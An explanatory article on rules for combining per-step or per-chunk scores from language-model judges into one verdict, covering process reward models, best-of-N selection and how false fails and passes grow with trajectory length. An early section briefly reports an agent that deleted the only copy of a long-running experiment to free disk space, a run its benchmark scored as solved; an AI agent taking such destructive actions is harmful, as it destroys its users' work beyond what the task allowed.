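# Min, mean, product and any-failure rules for combining step or chunk judgments into one verdict

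## What does it mean to combine step judgments into one verdict?

Researchers and developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the work of another. The work it grades is a trajectory, which is the full record of a chain of reasoning or of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations as it carries out a task with software tools. A judge can give the whole trajectory one grade, but very often it separately grades each step, such as a line of reasoning or a single action, or each chunk, which is a longer stretch of the transcript. Ten steps then yield ten scores, and someone has to choose a rule for combining them into one verdict.

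A combining rule is the function that turns step judgments into one verdict. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) called the need for a single score "important but straightforward". It is important, but probably not straightforward, since the same ten scores can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Why judges score in pieces

The most obvious reason to judge an agent transcript in pieces is that it can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read in one call. Inspect Scout, a software package for scanning such transcripts, breaks them into segments that fit. A typical question for the judge, given in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, is whether the agent failed because of a broken or misconfigured environment. The judge answers the same prompt separately for each segment. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, the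 package then combines yes-or-no answers with "any" and numerical answers with the mean by default. A user who replaces a yes-or-no question with a numerical rating therefore also changes the default combining rule, perhaps without noticing.

People also want to know where a trajectory went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored that run as solved. A milder version of this problem occurs in mathematics, where a correct final answer can rest on wrong steps. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), people checked the reasoning behind correct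 final answers. For one model trained only on final answers, about one correct answer in five rested on at least one wrong step, though the raters disagreed enough to put the range at 8% to 32%.

Step scores are also useful for training. A pass or fail at the end of a hundred-step run gives the learning algorithm very little information about which step to change, while step scores provide feedback throughout the run. Lightman and colleagues point out that outcome and step labels carry the same information for a correct solution, but for an incorrect one the step labels also show where the mistake is.

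### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a judge that learns to give one score to the whole trajectory. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes judges trained only on whether each solution reached the correct final answer. With an ORM there is nothing to combine, because the score after the last word serves as the score for the solution. Its weakness is that its training labels count a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by luck. The ORM may still learn more than its labels contain. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, though they warned that this might be specific to their dataset.

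A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from a chain of k steps to k numbers between 0 and 1. Its training labels may come from another language model or from people, as with the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected across 75,000 solutions. They may also be Monte Carlo labels, for which a program finishes the trajectory many times from a given step and counts how often the ending is correct. Judges differ in what their scores estimate, and the right combining rule depends partly on that.

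Good step scores do not guarantee a good overall judgment. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) compared a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM) on mathematics problems. The PRM classified 80.4% of individual steps correctly, against 64.3% for the ORM, but the ORM classified 71.7% of whole solutions correctly, against 63.5% for the PRM. Part of the gap on whole solutions may come from the grading, since the final answer decided whether a solution counted as correct. But a PRM's step scores also have to be combined into one verdict, and a poor combining rule can yield a wrong verdict even when the step scores are good.

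### The rules

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the scores of n steps, each between 0 and 1, with higher meaning better. The rules in common use are:

- Any-failure: fail the trajectory if any score falls below a bar t.
- Minimum: min(p₁, …, pₙ).
- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
- Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- Geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
- Last step: pₙ.

Lightman and colleagues used the product because they wanted the probability that every step is correct. The usual argument for the minimum is that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts the minimum for this reason, even though the mean did slightly better in its own limited tests.

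The mean and the sum are the typical ways to combine step scores in work on agents, according to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data. A sum grows with every step that earns a positive score, so an agent could raise it just by taking more steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores for this reason.

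The geometric mean lies between the product and the mean. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns judges of reasoning about images, computes it by averaging the logarithms of the scores and exponentiating the result. Because the logarithm drops steeply near zero, one very low score lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower the ordinary mean. A score of exactly zero would make the result zero, so the method first adds a small constant. The geometric mean is also the n-th root of the product of n scores, and taking the root removes the product's direct dependence on length. For example, ten steps at 0.80 and a hundred steps at 0.80 both have a geometric mean of 0.80, while their products are 0.11 and nearly zero.

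The last-step rule uses only the final step's score. That score may still reflect the earlier steps, because the judge has usually processed them by then. The literature also includes a few other rules, such as taking the maximum score. Scorio, a software library for choosing among model outputs, includes the maximum "for completeness". The maximum did badly in the tests in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, as one would expect, because a single excellent step cannot make up for an error elsewhere.

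The any-failure rule is equivalent to putting a threshold t on the minimum score, because every step's score clears t exactly when the lowest one does. The minimum also provides a number, which is useful for comparing trajectories, while any-failure provides only a pass or fail.

Many judges report suspicion instead of quality, so a high score means a likely fault. If sᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, the step with the lowest quality score has the highest suspicion score, so the minimum rule becomes a maximum rule, and the trajectory fails if max(s₁, …, sₙ) exceeds 1 − t. Lightman and colleagues used this form when they had a large judge label solutions for smaller judges. A step counted as incorrect if the judge gave more than 20% probability to a negative label, and a solution counted as correct only if none of its steps were incorrect. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies the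 same idea to mathematical proofs. The judge votes sixteen times on each proposed error, and the proof's suspicion score is the highest vote count for any proposed error.

The direction of the question matters just as much for yes-or-no answers. Inspect Scout's default is "any", so a yes for one segment makes the overall answer yes. This is the any-failure rule when the question is whether something went wrong. But when the question is whether the agent checked its work, the same default is equivalent to taking the maximum of the good scores, the most lenient rule available, because one yes is enough for a favourable verdict.

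### Two trajectories, five scores

For example, a judge might score two trajectories of ten steps each. In trajectory A, it gives nine steps 0.95 and one step, not the last, 0.30. In trajectory B, it gives all ten steps 0.80.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score | Verdict with a bar of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (any-failure) | 0.30 | 0.80 | B | A fails, B passes |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.11 | A | both fail |
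| Mean | 0.885 | 0.80 | A | both pass |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.80 | A | both pass |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | A | both pass |

Only the minimum puts B ahead. The product, despite its reputation for strictness, puts A ahead because ten modest doubts lower it more than one serious doubt. The position of A's weak step matters only under the last-step rule, which would put B ahead, 0.80 to 0.30, if the 0.30 came at the end.

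Any-failure with a bar of 0.5 fails A and passes B. Whether that is right depends on what the scores reflect, which can't be determined from the arithmetic. If the 0.30 marks a real and decisive error, A is a single-step failure, and the mean hides it by averaging it with nine good scores. If each 0.80 marks a small real fault and the faults add up to bad work, B is a diffuse failure, and any-failure misses it. Both trajectories might also be fine, if the judge scored one step in A low only because it was unusual and scored every step in B a little too low.

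The verdict also depends on the threshold. B barely passes at 0.80, which corresponds to the 20% suspicion limit of Lightman and colleagues, but fails on all ten steps at 0.81.

### False fails and false passes

A combined verdict can fail a good trajectory, which is a false fail, or pass a bad one, which is a false pass. Both terms depend on the standard for "good", which could be the correct final answer, a passing test, or the absence of any wrong step. The run that deleted the experiment is good by its benchmark's test but plainly bad by the standard of its steps, so a "fail" verdict could be wrong or right depending on which standard is used.

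The per-step false-alarm rate, a, is the chance that the judge marks a good step as bad, and the per-step miss rate, b, is the chance that it marks a bad step as good. When the judge gives numerical scores, both rates depend on the passing threshold, and raising it can only increase a and reduce b. Under the any-failure rule, a single false alarm fails a good trajectory, so false fails tend to become more common as trajectories get longer. A false pass requires the judge to miss every bad step and raise no false alarms on the good ones.

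False passes and false fails can occur at very different rates. Rahman and colleagues asked judges to read runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and either name the first mistake or declare the run clean. A run counted as failed if the judge named any step, which is in effect the any-failure rule. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the 306 runs that had truly failed, so its false-pass rate was 18%. But only 60.9% of the runs it flagged had truly failed, which means it wrongly failed about 55% of the 294 correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite imbalance, with about 68% false passes and 17% false fails. The rule and the runs were the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the judges.

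### Verdicts and rankings

People use a combined score to reach a verdict on one trajectory or to rank several. For a verdict, they compare the score with a fixed threshold and pass or fail the trajectory. They use rankings most often for best-of-N selection, which means sampling N trajectories for one task and keeping the one with the highest combined score. Lightman and colleagues did this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem.

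A ranking needs only the right order among candidates for the same task, so the best candidate can still rank first when a harsh judge or a hard task lowers every score. Those lower scores can make a verdict wrong, because its threshold has to mean the same thing from one task to the next. However, a verdict can reject all N candidates if they are all bad, while a ranking always returns a winner.

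The product and the geometric mean always rank trajectories of equal length in the same order, because taking the n-th root of every score preserves their order. In the example above, both rank A first. But with a threshold of 0.5, both trajectories fail under the product and pass under the geometric mean. When lengths differ, the rankings can differ too. Ten steps at 0.90 have a product of 0.35 and five steps at 0.85 have a product of 0.44, so the product ranks the shorter trajectory higher, while the geometric mean ranks the longer one higher.

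The finding that the choice of rule hardly matters comes from best-of-N selection, and it doesn't show that the rules would agree on a verdict. The example shows how badly they can disagree. For best-of-N selection, Lightman and colleagues reported 78.2% of problems solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and called the difference minor. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the product and the last-step rule were within about one percentage point of each other on average for each of four solution-generating models.

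Scores can rank answers well and still give poor verdicts at a fixed threshold. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested truth scores for the candidate answers on a menu. On arithmetic menus, a correct candidate outscored an incorrect one about 98.5% of the time. But with acceptance set at 0.5, the accepted answers were exactly right on only 88 of 200 menus, and on 55 the model accepted more than one candidate. Each candidate had a single score, so the test involved no combining rule, but a combined score can fall on the wrong side of a threshold in the same way.

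*RubricRefine* (2026) describes a loop that revises an agent's planned tool use until a judge gives it the top score of 10. The loop needs the judge to be reliable only at that top score. Best-of-N selection needs the judge to order any pair of candidates correctly, including two middling ones. A judge that is unreliable for middling candidates can do worse than picking at random.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that how well a mathematics PRM chooses among solutions can differ from how well it finds errors. They trained PRMs on three kinds of label and tested each one on choosing the best of eight solutions with the product rule, and on finding the first wrong step in a solution or declaring it error-free. The error-finding score is an F1, which is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and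 error-free solutions.

| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses completely, though the best-of-8 scores span only one point and simple majority voting beat all three PRMs with 66.2%. A fourth PRM, trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels, came last on both tests, so PRMs that rank solutions well aren't always bad at finding faulty steps. The results support the weaker claim that best-of-N accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of step verdicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how best-of-N is graded. Any solution with the right final answer counts as correct, even if its reasoning is flawed, so a judge isn't penalized for accepting flawed reasoning.

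Some researchers already treat finding errors and ranking solutions separately. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares several PRMs on both. For the PRMs that give unrestricted numerical scores, it finds errors using a threshold tuned for the best F1 on one set of problems, and it ranks solutions by their minimum score, without a threshold.

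## Which rule fits which kind of step score?

Published comparisons on mathematics differ on which combining rule works best. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found the product and the minimum about equally good. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the minimum. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues got their best results from the last step's score alone. Much of this disagreement probably arises because the scores mean different things in different studies. A score of 0.6 might be a 60% chance that the step is correct, a 60% chance that the solution will end in the right answer, or a mark of six out of ten for the quality of the step.

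The same step can get different scores depending on what the judge measures. Suppose a model starts a hard problem by correctly writing down what it has to find, but solves problems like this one only 10% of the time. A judge of correctness should score that step near 1, because nothing is wrong with it, while a judge that predicts eventual success should score it near 0.1. A judge of quality might give it five out of ten, since it is sound but doesn't achieve much.

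### When the score is the chance that the step is correct

PRMs usually estimate the chance that a step is correct if their training labels come from people, or from another language model that checks each step. The chain rule of probability shows how to combine such scores:

P(all n steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × … × P(step n correct, given steps 1 to n − 1 correct)

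The product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that its step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. The steps need to be independent only if the judge scores each one without assuming that the earlier ones are correct. For example, two steps might both be correct if one reading of an ambiguous question is the intended one, and both wrong otherwise. If that reading has an 80% chance of being intended and the judge scores the steps separately, each gets 0.80 and the product is 0.64, but the chance that both are correct is 0.80. A judge that took step 1 as correct would give step 2 a score of 1, and the product would be 0.80.

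Common training methods come close to meeting this condition. Zhang and colleagues discarded every step after the first one labelled wrong, and they prompted a labelling model to stop at the first error. Such data contains only steps whose predecessors were all labelled good, so a PRM trained on it should learn the conditional probability used in the chain rule.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds the chain rule into the training objective. The probability that the first error is at step j is the product of all the scores before j, times one minus the score at j. With scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.10, at step 2 with probability 0.18 and at step 3 with probability 0.036. The product of the three scores, 0.684, is the probability of no error.

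The chain rule also assumes that every score is based on the same evidence. A PRM normally scores a step after reading only the solution up to that point, and later steps can expose an earlier mistake. In an example from *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, a solution miscalculates the vertex of a parabola in its third step. A judge reading the solution forwards gave this step 0.46, while one reading it backwards gave it 0.05. A product of forward scores leaves out what later steps reveal about earlier ones.

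The minimum gives only an upper limit on the probability that the product is meant to estimate, because the chance that all the steps are correct can't be higher than the chance that the weakest one is. The limit is exact when all the doubts have one source, as with the ambiguous question, where the minimum of 0.80 is the right answer. The minimum is therefore safer when the judge marks down several steps for a single doubt, and the product is better when the judge counts each doubt once.

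The mean estimates the share of correct steps, which is a poor verdict on a proof with one decisive error. The last step's score, taken literally, is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, so it shouldn't reveal an error in any of them.

Early experiments with human labels mostly fit this account but don't support it strongly. In Lightman and colleagues' study, the product beat the minimum by three problems out of 500. Snell and colleagues later described the minimum as the best rule in that study, contrary to its figures. In 2024, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested seven rules on 500 competition problems, including the minimum, maximum, product, mean and last step. With a PRM trained on human labels, the minimum worked well for best-of-N selection and the product worked well for weighted voting, but the last-step rule did not do very well.

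Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The result therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. Suppose three ten-step solutions give answer X with 0.80 at every step, and one ten-step solution gives answer Y with 0.95 at every step. Y wins under the product rule, with a total of 0.60 to 0.32, but X wins under the minimum rule, with 2.40 to 0.95.

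The product gives a few high-scoring solutions more weight than many low-scoring ones, which helps when the most common answer is wrong. In an example from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* about the number of sides of a polygon, 132 solutions gave a wrong answer and 94 gave the right one. The weighted totals were 0.03 for the wrong answer and 17.3 for the right one.

The newer result from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* doesn't fit this account well, because the last step's score did marginally better than the product. The product should have been the natural choice, since the scores are supposed to be probabilities that a step is correct and the training objective multiplies them. A likely reason is that a PRM that detects an early error may give low scores to every later step, so the last score reflects the error, whatever it was trained to measure.

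### When the score is the chance of reaching the right answer

Monte Carlo labels instead measure how often a solver model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step, and Snell and colleagues used sixteen. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A hard label is either 1 or 0, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if any of the eight completions succeeded.

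Soft labels are noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, a label's standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight completions and 12.5 with sixteen. The labels also depend on the solver. A wrong step can get a high label if the solver recovers from it, and a correct step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the solver.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results look like a consequence of this. The PRM trained on their own Monte Carlo labels recognised 91% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems as error-free, but only 72% on the harder MATH problems, and 41% and 54% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. For the PRM trained on human labels, the figure stayed between 86% and 95%. One would expect this if the Monte Carlo PRM was partly scoring the problem's difficulty. However, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels recognised about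 94% or more on all four sets. On the hardest problems, it did so by rarely finding any errors, locating only 4% to 7% of them.

When each step's score is the chance of eventual success given all the steps so far, multiplying the scores counts the same doubt again at every step. For example, suppose two solutions to the same problem both end with a 0.90 chance of being right. One takes two steps and scores 0.50 and 0.90. The other takes five steps and scores 0.50 four times before reaching 0.90. The last-step rule gives both of them 0.90. The product gives the short one 0.45 and the long one 0.056, an eightfold difference between two solutions that are equally likely to be right. This happens because the product counts the initial uncertainty about the problem once in the short solution and four times in the long one.

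When step scores are chances of success, it is legitimate to multiply the ratios between consecutive scores. Let v₀ be the chance of success before the first step and vᵢ the chance after step i. The ratio vᵢ/vᵢ₋₁ shows how much step i changed the chance. If no v is zero, the product of these ratios is vₙ/v₀, because the intermediate terms cancel. All candidates for the same problem share the same v₀, so ranking them by this product is the same as ranking them by the last step's score. I think this is the cleanest argument for the last-step rule.

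Taking the minimum of these scores judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step. A solution whose score fell to 0.20 and then recovered to 0.95 has a minimum of 0.20, though it probably ends correctly. A user can ignore the dip if only the final answer matters, but may want to check it if the reasoning must also be sound.

The rules often agree because a solution that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. In the parabola example, the forward judge's five scores were 1.00, 0.91, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.00. The minimum, the product and the last step are all zero, and only the mean, at 0.48, does not clearly reject the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last-step score are identical for those solutions.

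Snell and colleagues' 2024 experiment supports the last-step rule for soft labels. They trained a PRM on soft labels from their own solver and tested it on the same 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. Scoring by the last step beat scoring by the minimum or the product, and they attributed the difference from earlier results to the soft labels. Under this rule a PRM works like an ORM, since only the final score counts. Yet their PRM beat an ORM built from the same base model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions sampled. They suggest that training on every step may help mainly by teaching the model better internal representations, even when the intermediate scores go unused.

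*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* similarly found that the last-step rule worked much better with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels than with human labels. The rule also worked much better for a judge trained on a mixture of step labels and final-answer labels, which makes sense because that judge was trained to assess the whole solution at the final step.

The case for using the last step's score is weaker with hard labels. If the solver has a 30% chance of success from some point, at least one of eight completions will succeed about 94% of the time. Even with a 5% chance, at least one will succeed about 34% of the time. A PRM trained on these labels should therefore give a high score to almost any position from which the solver can still succeed. Such a score is closer to "no fatal error so far" than to a chance of success, so the minimum is a reasonable way to combine these scores. Zhang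 and colleagues found that their PRMs got worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors as they required more successful completions for a good label.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and compared four rules across 54 combinations of base model, training objective, solution generator and test set. The averages were 47.45% for the mean rule, 47.34% for the minimum, 47.01% for the product and 45.88% for the maximum. It did not test the last-step rule, so the comparison doesn't show whether that rule suits Monte Carlo labels.

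The maximum does poorly on average, but its results depend heavily on the PRM's training objective. One objective, cross-entropy, pushes each score towards its label. Another trains the PRM only to rank correct steps above wrong ones. Averaging the published results separately for each objective gives the maximum 43.4% and the minimum 46.7% under cross-entropy, but 47.6% each under the ranking objective. This may be because cross-entropy gives nearly every solution at least one step with a score close to 1, so the maximum is almost the same for all of them. The best rule can therefore depend on the training objective, even when the labels are the same.

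### Do the labels decide which rule wins?

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model. Their results allow a fairly clean test of this advice, because two of their PRMs share a base model but differ in training data, one using Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and the other human labels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each PRM chose the best of eight solutions.

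| Generator and tests | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, seven main tests | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| 7B model, seven main tests | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| 72B model, seven main tests | Monte Carlo | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| 72B model, seven main tests | Human | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| 7B model, three Chinese tests | Monte Carlo | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
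| 7B model, three Chinese tests | Human | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| 72B model, three Chinese tests | Monte Carlo | 83.6 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| 72B model, three Chinese tests | Human | 83.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |

The results fit the theory well with the 7B generator on the main tests, where using the last step's score is the best rule for the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and the worst for the one trained on human labels. The other results don't show this reversal. The last-step rule is the worst for both PRMs with the 72B generator on the main tests and with the 7B generator on the Chinese tests, but it is the best for both with the 72B generator on the Chinese tests. The generator and the tests therefore seem to matter at least as much as the labels.

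Three other PRMs in the comparison also learned from Monte Carlo labels. On the main tests, the product beat the last step for all three with both generators, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Much of this advantage, which seems to count against the theory, comes from a single multiple-choice test, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. In the most extreme case, the product scored 83.4% on that test and the last step only 67.1%.

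The four Monte Carlo PRMs and two generators give eight comparisons between the last step and the product. Averaged over all seven tests, the last step wins only one. It wins six when the multiple-choice test is left out, though only one of those leads is larger than 0.7 points. Perhaps the final step of a multiple-choice solution is often little more than a letter, which would give a PRM trained on other kinds of problem very little to judge.

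The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released fit the theory better. The team kept a training example only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the error was, so the labels should better reflect whether each step is correct. With the 7B generator, using the product of the step scores beat using the last step's score by 1.5 points for the smaller PRM and 0.8 for the larger. With the 72B generator, the product led by 0.4 points for the smaller PRM and tied for the larger.

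The largest gaps in the comparison are for two versions of EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from a judge trained on whole solutions. With the 7B generator, using the last step's score solved about 59% of problems, and using the minimum solved about 63%. If each score measures only what its own step adds, as in the ratios above, the last score leaves out most of the solution, which could explain why it did worse even though the judge was trained on outcomes.

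### When the score is a graded quality

Some judges rate how useful, clear or efficient a step is. These ratings aren't probabilities, so probability theory doesn't supply a rule for combining them. The mean is suitable if a good step can make up for a bad one, and otherwise the minimum is.

Both assumptions can be right for the same solution. ReasonEval, a method from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024), scores each step separately for validity and redundancy. The minimum worked better for validity, and averages worked better for redundancy. This is expected, since one invalid step can ruin a proof, but a redundant step only makes it longer, so redundancy is better judged by how much of the solution is unnecessary.

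The mean also requires equal gaps between scores to represent equal differences in quality, which the minimum does not. Suppose one solution has scores of 1.00 and 0.20, and another has 0.65 twice. The second has the higher mean, 0.65 against 0.60. If a harsher judge squared every score, the first would have the higher mean, 0.52 against 0.42. The second solution has the higher minimum on both scales, because squaring doesn't change the order of the scores. This is a practical problem because many judges give marks out of ten with no guarantee that the gap between 2 and 3 means the same as the gap between 8 and 9.

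The scores in *Grounding the Score* (2026) lie between probabilities and ratings. The method converts the chance that a step is correct to a reward between −1 and 1, then moves the reward towards zero if the step depends on a doubtful reading of the image. A zero here means that the step couldn't be judged reliably, which isn't the same as a 50% chance of an error. The study compared five rules for choosing the best of eight solutions, with generators of three sizes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five tests.

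| Rule | 8B | 26B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| How far the solution gets before its first error | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of steps with a positive reward | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Bonus for unbroken runs of good steps | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Mean with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| No selection (one solution) | 32.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 |

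The rules rank in the same order for all three generators. The paper attributes the geometric mean's success to its use of the size of each reward, since a rule that only counts positive and negative steps mostly ignores the adjustment for doubtful images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted mean also uses the size of the rewards and came last every time. The extra weight on later steps more likely explains its poor results, since each reward concerns a single step and a late step is no better a guide to the whole solution than an early one. The study did not test the plain minimum, product or last step, so its ranking can't be merged with the ones from mathematics.

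### How large are the differences?

Most of the differences between the rules are small. Across the eleven PRMs that Zhang and colleagues evaluated on the main tests, the median gap between the best and worst of the three rules was 1.0 point with the 7B generator and 1.1 points with the 72B generator. Their tables don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives a rough idea of that variation. It repeated best-of-8 selection with three random seeds for each of ten PRMs, and the standard deviations on individual tests ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points. A one-point difference between rules on a single test could easily disappear in a second run. Some of the one-point gaps may still be real, because averages over seven tests vary less and two rules that choose from the same solutions are affected by much of the same randomness.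 But the 0.11-point difference between the mean and the minimum in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

The gap of two to three points between the best and worst rules in *Grounding the Score* is more convincing because it appeared with all three generators. The geometric mean led the second-best rule by only about half a point.

The choice of judge usually matters more than the choice of rule. Zhang and colleagues' eleven PRMs solved between 61.6% and 69.3% of problems with the product rule, using the same candidates from the 7B generator. Only the EurusPRMs gained more than two points from a change of rule.

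Once the step scores exist, trying several rules takes almost no extra compute, so a developer can test them on problems with known answers. However, a small test won't distinguish rules with similar accuracy. Suppose a developer tests two rules on 500 problems, and on only 20 of them one rule gives a correct choice and the other a wrong one. If the first rule is correct on 13 of those 20 and the second on the other 7, the first leads by 1.2 percentage points. Two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

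## How do false fails and false passes change with length when judge errors are independent?

The choice of rule matters much more for pass-or-fail verdicts than for best-of-N selection, especially when trajectories are long. A few simple assumptions are enough to derive the error rates for each rule.

The calculations below assume that the judge's errors are independent, meaning that once you know which steps are good and which are bad, a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Real judges often make linked errors, which can change the results considerably. The calculations also assume that the judge is as accurate on step 200 as on step 2. The scores and error rates are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

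### False fails under the any-failure rule

Under the any-failure rule, a good trajectory passes only if the judge clears all n of its steps. The judge clears each good step with probability 1 − a, so it clears all n with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, and the false-fail rate is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Per-step false-alarm rate (a) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
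| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.026% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% | 12% |

A judge that correctly passes 99% of good steps is tolerable on ten-step solutions, but it fails 87% of good 200-step agent runs. It raises an average of two false alarms in each of these runs, and under the any-failure rule one is enough to fail the run.

While the false-fail rate is small, it is roughly n × a, so doubling the length roughly doubles it. To keep the false-fail rate at a target F, the judge needs a per-step rate of a = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n). For F = 5% and n = 200, that is about 0.026%, or one false alarm in roughly 3,900 good steps. Statisticians use the same formula to correct for running many significance tests at once.

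Such a low rate is also hard to verify. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 simulated customer-support runs, 100 of them clean and 300 with one planted fault each. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check every step raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But with only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6% per run.

Each clean run had six steps. If the true false-alarm rate were 3.6% per six-step run and errors were independent, the judge would fail about 70% of good 200-step runs. A perfect record on short runs is therefore weak evidence about long ones. To show with 95% confidence that the per-step false-alarm rate a is below 0.026%, a tester would need nearly 12,000 good steps with no false alarms.

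### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A trajectory with m bad steps among n falsely passes only if the judge misses all m bad steps and clears the other n − m. If the judge misses a bad step with probability b and flags a good step with probability a, the false-pass rate is bᵐ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. The second factor shrinks as the trajectory gets longer, so the false-pass rate falls even if the judge gets no better at recognising errors.

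Suppose a trajectory has one bad step, the judge misses bad steps 30% of the time, and a is 1%. The judge flags the bad step 70% of the time regardless of the trajectory's length, but the share of bad trajectories that fail is higher than 70% and grows with length.

| Steps | Good trajectories that fail | Bad trajectories that fail | Difference, in points | Bad trajectories that fail only through flags on good steps |
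|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 73% | 63 | 3% |
| 50 | 39% | 82% | 42 | 12% |
| 200 | 87% | 96% | 9 | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 30% |

At 200 steps the judge fails 96% of bad trajectories, up from 73%, but more than a quarter of all bad trajectories fail only because the judge flagged a correct step. Although those verdicts are right, anyone who reads the judge's explanation will look for the error in the wrong place.

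The difference between the two failure rates is a better measure of how well the judge separates sound outputs from flawed ones. With one bad step, the difference is (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − a − b), which falls towards zero as n grows. At 500 steps, the judge fails nearly everything, so its verdict carries almost no information.

As trajectories get longer, however, only a failure becomes less informative. The chance that a bad trajectory passes, divided by the chance that a good one does, is (b / (1 − a))ᵐ, which doesn't depend on n. If half of all trajectories are bad, then with these rates 23% of those that pass are bad, whether they have 10 steps or 500. Of those that fail, 88% are bad at 10 steps, but only 53% are at 200 steps, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Few good trajectories pass when they are that long.

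Mohammadi measured this kind of undeserved credit directly, by comparing each faulty run with the clean run from which it came. One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty and clean runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged the matching clean runs at the same rate.

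The most extreme case was a judge with 8 billion parameters, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It caught 99% of the faults but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. It still named the correct step for about three quarters of the faults it flagged.

The same subtraction gives small differences for the judges of software repairs that Rahman and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 flagged failed runs only 27 percentage points more often than correct ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15 points more often. The failed and correct runs were not matched pairs, so these differences measure the judges' skill only roughly.

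Some benchmarks avoid the problem by giving a judge credit on a flawed solution only if it names the first wrong step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two such benchmarks in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. On these benchmarks, extra false alarms can't raise the score on flawed solutions, and they often lower it.

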